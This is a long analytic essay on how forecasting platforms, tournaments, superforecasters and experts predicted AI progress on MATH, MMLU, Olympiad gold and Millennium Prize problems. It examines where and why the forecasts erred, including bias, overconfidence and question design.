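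Scores on an earlier benchmark, LAMBADA, had also jumped suddenly. It requires a system to guess the last word of a story passage. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) introduced the benchmark and reported that none of the standard language models tested scored above 1%. The best score of any method was 7.3%, about where MATH began. Within a year the best score was 49%. Most later researchers had their systems choose a word from the passage instead of from the whole vocabulary, which probably explains much of the gain. Progress then slowed. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) reports that later systems reached 56% and then 63%, well short of the estimated human score of 86%.

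LAMBADA is a single example, and people raised it only after seeing the MATH result, so it would be unfair to treat it as the obvious comparison. But when Steinhardt's group looked at a 2021 chart of progress on many benchmarks, they often saw the same pattern of a huge early gain followed by slower ones. MATH was only months old when the contest opened, and researchers had tried very few systems on it, so the score of 6.9% reflected a lack of attempts as well as a lack of ability. OpenAI's latest public model scored 19.1% when Google's team tested it for the Minerva paper, but the published record was still 6.9%.

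MMLU scores rose faster than forecasters expected, though without any comparable surprise in method. DeepMind's Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021, little more than two months after the contest closed, already exceeding the forecast for June 2022. Its successor, Chinchilla, reached 67.5% in March 2022 with a quarter of the parameters, because DeepMind had trained it on much more text.

### The cap, the pay and the date

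Hypermind capped how wide a forecast could be, and the cap varied by question. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, complained that it made his own forecasts and the crowd's "much narrower than they ought to be". In his notes from the time, he asked why the maximum spread was so low. After the results came in, he thought there was about a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if the format had been less restrictive.

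Lifland's forecast for MATH was narrower than the form allowed. He would have liked to enter a combination of curves, one covering much higher scores, but he was about 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. So the form's limit on spread probably didn't cause the miss on MATH, though it may have caused the one on MMLU.

A separate forecast supports this. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Its members used a tool that accepted any distribution. Minerva's score of 50.3% in 2022 fell at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score four years later. They would presumably have thought that score very unlikely in 2022. Their forecast was even lower than that of the Hypermind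 crowd, who expected 52% by 2025, and neither the cap nor the poor pay can explain it.

The timing of Minerva's release excuses the forecasting miss less than it seems to. Google's researchers published the Minerva paper on 29 June 2022, and *Minerva* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2022) announced it on Google's blog on 30 June, the day the forecasts resolved. If the researchers had waited until July, the official result would have been 6.9%, and the crowd would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the crowd would then have missed on the following year's question, because its forecast for June 2023 was only 21%, less than half of Minerva's score.

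### The 2023 round

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, after an hour-long exercise with his research group. For MATH he combined several methods. By his count, scores had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would give 85% a year later. He expected progress to slow to 60% of that rate after the first big gain, which lowered the estimate to 71%. He also got 71% by listing possible improvements to Minerva and adding up their likely gains. He put the chance that nobody would make significant progress at 12%.

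He then looked at Metaculus, a forecasting website that combines its users' predictions, and moved his median up to 73%, towards the 74% he found there. Hypermind ran the same questions again, and its forecasters had until mid-August to update:

| Median forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind (July 2022) | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus | 74% | about 83% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
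| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and too little on MMLU. These are good results, but two are too few to show that a forecaster is well calibrated, and needlessly wide ranges would also put most results near the middle. Steinhardt's 80% interval for MATH ran from 55% to 90%. His success and that of Metaculus are also not independent, because he had drawn on its forecast.

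Hypermind arguably did best on MATH. Its median was a little further from the result than the other two medians, but its range was narrower and still contained the result. On MMLU, the result was far outside Hypermind's range for the second year in a row.

That second miss was easier to avoid than the first. Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics questions, scoring 75.0% to Chinchilla's 54.9%. Those subjects made up 19 of the 57 in the benchmark. Simply using Minerva for them would have added

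(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points,

for a total of 74.2%. Hypermind's median for a year later was lower than what two existing systems could already do together. Steinhardt pointed this out while the question was still open. By October 2022 another Google model had scored 75.2%.

One participant, commenting on *AI forecasting two years in*, suspected that Hypermind's forecasters knew less about AI. The platform also displayed the current score, which may have lowered uninformed guesses. Another reader wondered whether some people had never updated their old forecasts. These are plausible problems with how the forecasts were collected, but nobody has measured their effects.

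Metaculus has scored worse on AI questions than on its questions overall. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the Hypermind contest, compared the scores using a measure that rewards putting a high probability close to the actual result. Metaculus averaged 0.70 on AI questions and 2.17 on all its resolved questions that asked for a number or date. In the discussion under Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022*, one contributor warned against reading too much into MATH and MMLU, citing an earlier analysis that found weak evidence that Metaculus users had overestimated progress on AI questions.

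### A good forecast with some of the wrong reasons

Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could later check both the forecast and the reasoning behind it. The new MATH record came from OpenAI researchers who had trained GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, to write out solutions in separate steps. The table compares the gains he had thought likely with his later estimate of how much each source contributed.

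| Source of improvement | Expected gain (points) | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A better method than voting for choosing among answers | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training text | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
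| More general training text | Not considered | 2 |

The later estimates add up to 18 points, close to the actual gain of 19.3. His median had implied a gain of about 23, so he was roughly right about the total but misjudged how much each source would contribute. He had expected around 17 points from the first three sources, which supplied 7, and about 6 at most from the three that concern the underlying model, which supplied 11. These errors largely offset each other, much as two errors did in the early climate models that got temperature right.

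Steinhardt expected the biggest gain to come from a better method than voting. The OpenAI researchers did find one, and it added about 10 points, but they had used training data that the contest's rules didn't allow. Had the result counted, the record would have been near 80%.

The gain from step-by-step reasoning was within the range he had considered, but he had mainly been thinking of better ways to prompt a finished model. He now thinks the gain came from training GPT-4 on its own correct solutions, which the researchers had done only to get the steps into a consistent format. Similar training had raised another model's score on an easier mathematics test from 74% to 82%, so he credits it with 8 points here.

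He had also assumed that each new system would keep the advantages of the last one, but the OpenAI team used only 1.5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of mathematical text for its extra training, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. The loss of a point is still uncertain, because OpenAI hadn't said what text it used for GPT-4's main training, which may already have included plenty of mathematics. All the figures in the last column are one person's guesses about a largely secret system, made after he knew the total.

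His reasoning about MMLU was better, because he had expected the gains to come mainly from general improvements to language models, and GPT-4 set the record without any special training for the benchmark. He had also mentioned better step-by-step prompts and looking up facts in a database. Neither played a part, but he had not relied heavily on either and had expected little from the database. His main error was to somewhat underestimate how much the larger model would help.

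### How much each kind of error contributed

The 2022 MATH forecast missed mostly because it relied on the wrong model of progress. A forecast based on model size gives a score of about 10%, and PaLM's result shows that this was nearly right for the effect of size. Mathematical training and voting then added more than 40 points, an unknown share of which came from step-by-step reasoning. A wider range alone would not have been enough to include the result. Steinhardt's 2023 forecast had a wide range, with a 90th percentile 17 points above the median, but the same margin in 2021 would have reached only about 30%.

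Overconfidence made the error worse. Forecasters couldn't reasonably have been expected to predict voting and step-by-step reasoning in detail, but they had enough information to give a score above 20% a real chance. The benchmark's creators had said that progress would require a new method, and scores on other benchmarks had jumped soon after their release. Without the forecasters' rationales, we can't tell how many had considered mathematical training and dismissed it. If some had, part of the error was a wrong parameter. The cap contributed little, if anything, to the error.

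The most likely faults in the 2022 MMLU forecast are a growth rate that was too low and a range that was too narrow, perhaps because of the form's cap. The cap could plausibly have decided whether that result counted as a miss. It explains less about Hypermind's MMLU forecast the following year, when the median was almost 14 points too low and below a figure that anyone could have calculated from two published papers.

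## Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had stronger credentials than Hypermind's forecasters, spent far longer on the task and explained their reasoning at length, but they still underestimated AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the tournament with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, meaning generalists with top records in earlier tournaments, and the other 80 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or extinction risk in general. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that nobody had systematically asked a large group about all these dangers together.

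### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to the end of October 2022, in four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, as Matt Clancy describes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. Towards the end, teams read one another's written summaries. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

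The organisers used a standard scoring rule to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. They could not judge in 2022 whether a forecast about 2100 was right, so for longer-range questions they rewarded people for coming close to the median forecast of participants they had not interacted with. They also gave prizes for rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The tournament covered 59 topics, many with several dates, and the Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions. The institute announced with its accuracy report that 38 of these questions had resolved by mid-2025.

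The tournament had few AI specialists. Only 32 of the experts worked on AI, and about half of all the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Hadshar (2023) counts five to nine AI experts on each of the main questions about when advanced AI would arrive, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants.

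### What the two groups expected of AI

Four of the resolved questions tracked what AI systems could do. Two used MATH and MMLU, and a third used QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

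| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, but the experts were closer on each. Their probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. If only a few AI experts answered these questions, one or two who gave high probabilities could have accounted for much of that lead.

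A group figure can also hide how confident individual forecasters were. If nine forecasters gave an event a 2% chance and one gave it 75%, their average would be 9.3%, the same as the superforecasters' figure for MATH. Nine of the ten would then be badly overconfident, even though the group's figure looks only moderately low.

### Forecasts that went out of date

The tournament opened in June 2022, and at the end of that month Minerva raised the record on MATH from 6.9% to 50.3%. A forecast made in the first stage could therefore be badly out of date within days.

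Suppose a superforecaster in mid-June put the 95th percentile for MATH at 55%. That would have looked generous, since it was 48 points above the record and well above the 31% that Hypermind's crowd had expected by 2024. Two weeks later the record was less than five points below 55%, so the same forecast in effect meant being 95% sure that progress would almost stop, even if the forecaster's views on AI had not changed. An organiser who compared the old range with the final result would see severe overconfidence, when much of the problem was an outdated starting figure.

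Participants had four more months to notice Minerva and revise their forecasts. McCluskey's account suggests why some may not have. The organisers asked each person to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more, and the website made new discussion hard to find. The debate ran for nearly three months, but he thought it mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks.

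Other people did use the new result that summer, as Steinhardt did in his July forecasts, made while the tournament was still running.

Stale information also can't explain the other misses. The best MMLU score had been 67.5% since March, three months before the tournament began, yet superforecasters gave the eventual MMLU result a lower probability than the eventual MATH result. The Olympiad question had no current score that forecasters could have been out of date on.

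### What the forecasters wrote

Each team summarised its members' main arguments, and Hadshar collected those about when advanced AI would arrive and how much computation it would use. These arguments are indirect evidence about the benchmark forecasts, but they show how participants thought AI progress worked.

The teams knew that more computation and data were the main driver of AI progress, and several wrote that AI might keep improving as developers used more of both. Some noted that AI had recently reached milestones earlier than experts had predicted. But they also argued that larger models might stop improving without a new breakthrough, that AI enthusiasts had a long history of failed predictions, and that spending could not keep growing at its recent rate. One team calculated that the trend in spending would lead to a $200 billion training run by 2023 or 2024, more than the budget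 of even the biggest companies.

That last argument was right that spending on that scale was impossible, but slower growth in spending needn't mean slow growth in scores. On MATH, training on mathematical text and voting among answers had just raised scores far more than a larger model did alone. Forecasters who inferred a limit on scores from a limit on spending had either left better methods out of their model or underrated them. The summaries don't show which error was more common.

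McCluskey found that many superforecasters thought the recent advances in AI were more of the hype that had led to disappointment before. He could not get them to look closely enough at the technology to see why he disagreed. Treating AI as one of many overpromised inventions is a sensible place to start, but it gives little weight to evidence specific to AI, so a forecaster who relies on it will be slow to notice when AI stops following the pattern.

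Some of the written reasons were grounds for wider ranges, whether the forecaster expected fast or slow progress. One team compared AI progress to an S-shaped curve and wrote that during the fast phase "it's impossible to determine where the inflection point will be". If so, the slowdown might have been years away, and forecasters should have given rapid progress a substantial chance. Another team admitted that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". Both statements show that participants had considered the possibility that later came true, though neither proves that their ranges were too narrow.

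Debate did not clearly improve the forecasts. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI fell by 38% during the tournament, while that of the AI experts' estimates rose by 35%. According to McCluskey, experts cut their forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million during the discussions. The AI sceptics expected it to cost $100 million in 2030. By 2023, McCluskey had already seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single planned model from Anthropic.

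The wording of a question mattered as well. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2100. They gave a 3.8% chance of this happening by 2070, although it can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. The gap is small, but it suggests that people partly made up their probabilities for distant events as they answered.

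### Why simple rules did well

Across all 38 resolved questions, the typical individual failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The comparison doesn't show that human judgment about AI is worthless or that everyone should extend a trend line instead.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the mix of questions. Many asked about unlikely events that did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no nuclear attack will do very well in most years, even though it uses no information about nuclear deterrence. On the AI questions, a similar rule that predicts no change would have missed both the rise in MATH scores and the Olympiad gold.

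Here is an invented example. Suppose the no-change rule beats the typical forecaster by 0.3 standard deviations on 34 questions and loses by 1.5 on the four AI questions. Its average lead is

(34 × 0.3 − 4 × 1.5) / 38 = 0.11 standard deviations.

The rule comes out ahead overall even though it failed on every AI question.

Extrapolating the trend is a more serious alternative for forecasting AI, but it requires a series of past results. Steinhardt's straight-line projection of 85% on MATH by June 2023 turned out to be too steep, though it would at least have given forecasters reason to take high scores seriously. For the Olympiad, there was no series of AI medals to extrapolate from.

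Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which would move a forecaster from the middle of the field to roughly the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend. The size of the gain suggests that individual forecasts had a lot of random error, but taking the median would have improved the AI forecasts little if most participants expected too little progress.

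Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So the superforecasters were skilled in general but still forecast AI poorly.

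### The opposite mistake on climate technology

Participants made large errors about climate technology too, this time by expecting too much. These are the median forecasts for 2024:

| | Superforecasters | Climate experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

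Forecasters may have underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in hydrogen for the same reason. If people expect every technology to improve at a fairly normal pace, they will underestimate the unusually fast ones and overestimate the unusually slow ones.

This might explain the hydrogen forecasts, but it fits carbon capture badly. Machines captured only 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, so a forecast of 0.32 million must have assumed growth far beyond any ordinary pace. Perhaps forecasters believed companies' plans for new plants. If so, they trusted an industry's promises about carbon capture while dismissing similar promises about AI as hype, so they weren't applying the same habit to both technologies.

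Specialists in both AI and climate expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. People who work on a technology may simply tend to be optimistic about it, and the AI experts could have done better because their field happened to do well. In that case, their lead is weaker evidence that they understood AI progress better.

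The AI results don't justify expecting faster progress in every technology, because doing so would have made the climate forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture even worse.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to use short-run questions to learn whose forecasts of distant dangers to trust. In its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

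But when the institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk, the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

This is partly to be expected. Most of the 38 questions had little to do with AI, so participants could score well by correctly predicting that rare disasters would not happen. Participants also had similar overall accuracy, which makes any link between accuracy and their other beliefs hard to detect. A test using only the AI questions would be more relevant, but four questions are too few to rank people reliably, especially since their outcomes are probably correlated.

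Better short-run questions might not settle the argument either. In a follow-up study that Karger describes in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the risk from AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants also said how various events by 2030 would change their estimates. On average, they could expect the answer to even the most useful question to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point. Someone could therefore accept that their MATH forecast was wrong and still keep nearly the same view of the distant future.

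### Bias or overconfidence

The reported probabilities allow a rough version of the z-score test. If 9.3% is the chance that superforecasters gave to a MATH score at least as high as the actual one, the result was at about their 91st percentile, or 1.3 standard deviations above the median of a normal distribution. The same conversion for the other questions gives:

| | MATH | MMLU | QuALITY | Olympiad | Mean | Standard deviation |
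|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| AI experts | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The superforecasters' row looks like a case of bias. All four results are well above the median, by broadly similar amounts, and three would still have fallen inside a 90% interval.

Four related questions can't establish this on their own. If they were independent, a mean of 1.4 would be 2.8 standard errors from zero. With a correlation of 0.7 between them, they are equivalent to about 1.3 independent questions, and the mean is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. One unexpectedly good period for language models could produce that. For the AI experts, the mean is only about 0.9 standard errors from zero, which is quite compatible with good calibration.

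Later forecasts strengthen the evidence that the superforecasters were biased. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters, who had by then seen the earlier misses, again underestimated AI by more than the experts did.

Bias therefore explains the superforecasters' errors better than overconfidence does, and it most likely came from a causal model in which AI progress was mostly hype or about to slow. Overconfidence also contributed, most clearly in the 2.3% chance they gave to Olympiad gold by 2025, and it may have been worse among individuals than the group figures suggest. The evidence that the AI experts were biased or overconfident is weak.

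## Mathematics milestones on prediction platforms, markets and expert panels

The 2022 tournament closed in October of that year, so its forecasts can't show how participants would have reacted to later news. Prediction platforms and markets stay open for years, and their mathematics forecasts changed often between 2022 and 2026. Each change could mean that forecasters rethought what drives AI progress or that they only revised their expected dates.

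### How a platform or a market arrives at its number

On Metaculus, people enter a probability or a range of dates, and the site combines these into a median that gives recent predictions more weight, according to its *FAQ*. This generally works well. In the discussion under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a contributor gives an average Brier score of 0.127 across all questions, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. Accuracy was worse on questions where forecasts moved a lot.

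In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses play money. If the contract costs 40 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance expects an average profit of 20 cents from buying it. Such purchases push the price up until buying and selling balance, so people usually read a 40-cent price as a 40% chance. Traders with strong views and plenty of money move the price a lot, while those who are unsure can stay out.

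A market price doesn't reveal anyone's causal model. A price of 40% could mean that all traders think the chance is 40%, or that half think AI is nearly there while the rest think it needs a new invention. The price also reflects doubts that have little to do with AI's ability, such as whether any company will enter a contest and how the judge will treat an ambiguous result. Comments and related questions are better evidence of what traders believe.

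Long waits also discourage traders from correcting prices. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens within four years costs 40 cents, and a trader thinks the chance is only 30%. Betting against it costs 60 cents and, by the trader's estimate, returns 70 on average, a gain of 17%, or about 4% a year. Many traders would rather invest their money elsewhere, so a price can stay 10 points away from what informed people believe.

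### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly six-problem contest for school students. In late 2021 two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about when an AI would win gold. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their odds. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at under 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Christiano also gave a chance of under 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests.

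They staked reputation, which Christiano measured in bits. With Yudkowsky at exactly 16%, the two possible outcomes give

log2(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky for gold,

log2(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits to Christiano for no gold.

One bit means that someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano agreed with a critic that this was too much, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question. Both had also considered gold unlikely, so the bet tested only whose forecast was less wrong.

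Other forecasts from 2022 varied widely. The superforecasters in that year's tournament gave the eventual result a 2.3% chance. On Manifold, a trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, then complained that the bet would mostly lock up money for years. Manifold's play-money traders were therefore closer than either bettor, though one commenter remarked that the market had behaved oddly at first.

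### What moved the Olympiad price

Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* tracked the bet until it ended. The spring prices below come from copies of Manifold pages saved in those months, so they may reflect slightly earlier trades.

| Date | Price of gold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% |
| July 2024, after an AI reached silver standard | Up by about 30 points |
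| April 2025 | 80% |
| May 2025 | 82% |
| 12 July 2025 | 45% |
| Later in July 2025, after OpenAI announced gold | 93% |

After Google DeepMind's silver result, traders who already expected specialised proof programs to reach gold could bring the date forward without adopting a new model. Christiano thought the result fitted his expectations quite well. He had expected AI to manage the easiest problems and some fairly mechanical kinds, such as geometry and certain inequalities, and estimated that these would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

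A comment about an OpenAI model a few months later is better evidence of a change in how the trader explained AI progress. The trader wrote that winning mathematics contests no longer seemed to require special mathematical training, as long as a language model could spend more time on hard problems. The trader now counted time spent reasoning as a driver of progress. The market price can't show how many others agreed.

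The fall from about 80% to 45% is harder to explain, because AI had not become worse at mathematics. Some of it may have come from traders' disagreement about whether the AI had to exist before the July contest or only by the end of the year. Christiano posted a long clarification that favoured the earlier deadline. In Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO*, the related markets stood at 80% for gold by the end of 2025 and 68% for gold at that year's Olympiad, so the choice of deadline might explain about 12 of the 35 points. Traders may also have grown doubtful because no company had announced an attempt.

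One trader on Manifold stayed out of the market because AI systems would have seen the published solutions by the end of the year, and because the outcome would depend on whether "two random people" thought the test was fair. People who stay out over such doubts may know a lot about AI, but the market price doesn't reflect what they know.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress, because the five problems were no harder than those AI could already solve and the sixth was far harder. Christiano was right that an AI could win with a favourable set of problems. But he had mainly been thinking of a traditional theorem prover, and he thought a language model was very unlikely to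 solve hard combinatorics problems, which often need an improvised idea. At least one Manifold trader had also expected the winner to be more than a language model.

Christiano first guessed that gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate the same week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He thinks wanting to stay consistent kept his final probability too low. But he also wrote, shortly before the 2025 contest, that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, and he considered this the main reason for his miss. If so, his range was acceptable and progress was unusually fast. He was still wrong about which kind of system would win, a structural error that could not be seen from his probability alone.

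The result could easily have led to a dispute because, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the Olympiad's president said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computation they used or whether people had helped. Christiano had prepared for this by agreeing to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

### Why the Metaculus date hardly moved

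Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) covered a narrower event. In October 2024, Metaculus gave a median of July 2026, with the middle half of the forecast between March 2025 and October 2028. Just before the 2025 contest, the estimate was 21 June 2026. After OpenAI and Google won gold, it moved slightly later, to 15 August 2026.

The median's move from June to August doesn't show that forecasters ignored the news. Neither winner was open source, so the medals didn't settle the question. Because the Olympiad takes place in July, the move means little more than that the chance of success by the 2026 contest fell from just above 50% to just below it. Asking for a date makes this look like a two-month delay, which is a small flaw in the question format.

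By mid-June 2026, CoinRithm, a website that collects market prices, listed an 80% chance on Manifold that an AI would get a perfect score at that year's Olympiad. It also listed a Polymarket contract on an AI winning any gold in 2026 at only 82%. Gold should have been close to certain, since it is far easier than a perfect score and AI had already won it a year earlier. In July, AI systems got perfect scores.

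The gap probably came from the contract's rules and a lack of traders. Orrery's *The market moved* lists the same Polymarket contract at 57 cents, with a trading volume of about $60, and ties its outcome to the IMO Grand Challenge. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that this challenge required the AI to be open source. Anyone who read the 57 cents as a judgment of AI's mathematical ability would have been badly misled.

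### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

A single question can't show whether Metaculus forecasters usually underestimate AI progress. A tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 is better evidence because it had 111 questions and prize money. Open Philanthropy's 2023 review covered the 69 questions that had resolved and checked where each result fell in the crowd's distribution. If the crowd was well calibrated, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

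The review found no evidence of bias in the crowd's forecasts overall. When it separated the questions by subject, however, it found that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing and in the number of research papers. The crowd had also slightly overestimated economic measures, but by an amount that chance could explain. This is a real example of conditional bias, in which opposite errors on different subjects cancelled out in the total.

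One possible explanation is that forecasters misjudged how inputs affect benchmark scores. If they thought scores depended on computing power and research effort, they overestimated those inputs and still underestimated the scores, so giving them the true inputs would have made their benchmark forecasts worse. The evidence is limited because some questions measured the inputs poorly. Several concerned a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do little AI work. The number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

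The crowd was overconfident too. When its forecasts were too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowd were well calibrated, the second range would contain four times as many results as the first.

Long horizons and small crowds explain these misses less well. The review found no link between accuracy and either the time until a question resolved or the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100. It also found no misses like the one on MATH, where a paper came out just before the deadline. An earlier Metaculus series showed no bias across its 34 resolved questions, but there were too few to divide by subject.

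### The expert panel and the Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Only one had been solved by 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new expert panel about the rest. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer monthly surveys. The panel, known as LEAP, includes highly cited AI scientists, staff of leading AI companies, economists and policy specialists. It also has separate groups of superforecasters and members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and their written reasons averaged 92 words.

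The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

The first solution came within about a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that they can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

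Then on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the proof passed several checkers. Claude's contribution easily counts as substantial help, since Alpöge wrote in the letter announcing the proof that he guided the work towards the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

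A forecast of 60% for something that then happens is not a bad miss, and its Brier score is 0.16. But the question didn't ask when within those 15 years a solution would come. If an expert thinks the chance is the same every year, a total chance of P over 15 years implies

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/15).

If the chance is the same every year, the median expert's forecast implies a 5.9% chance in the first year, compared with 2.3% for someone who answered 30% and 10.5% for someone who answered 81%. Most experts presumably expected AI to keep improving and would have given the first year a lower chance than this. The early date should therefore have surprised nearly the whole panel, even though most members leaned towards the right answer.

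One early success can't show whether the panel misunderstood AI progress or made a reasonable forecast that was followed by an unlikely early result. The disagreement between experts is more informative. Experts who answer 20% and 90% after reading much the same evidence probably have different ideas about what AI needs to do original mathematics. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so profession doesn't explain the disagreement. Across the questions that let experts give a range, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. An expert who had also given weight to colleagues' models would have had a much wider range.

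### Market prices for the same problems

Small markets on the Millennium problems sometimes contradicted each other. In July 2025 Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. On the same day, another Manifold market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave 55% to the years from 2025 to 2029. A trader who bet on a solution in the first market for 31 and against one in the second for 45 would have paid 76 and received 100 either way, provided the two markets resolved the same way. Traders had not closed the gap, probably because the profit was in play money that might stay locked up until 2030.

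Forecasts from small groups on Metaculus were no steadier. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2033 in January 2025, based on 14 forecasters. By July, the median of 16 forecasters was July 2036. A couple of new forecasters could have caused that delay, so it is weak evidence of a new theory of AI.

The rules made an even bigger difference. Here are two sets of prices from June 2026, the first from Manifold by way of CoinRithm and the second from Kalshi, as shown in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*:

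| Deadline | A problem is solved (Manifold) | The Clay Institute awards a prize (Kalshi) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 13% | 3% |
| End of 2027 | 42% | 13% |

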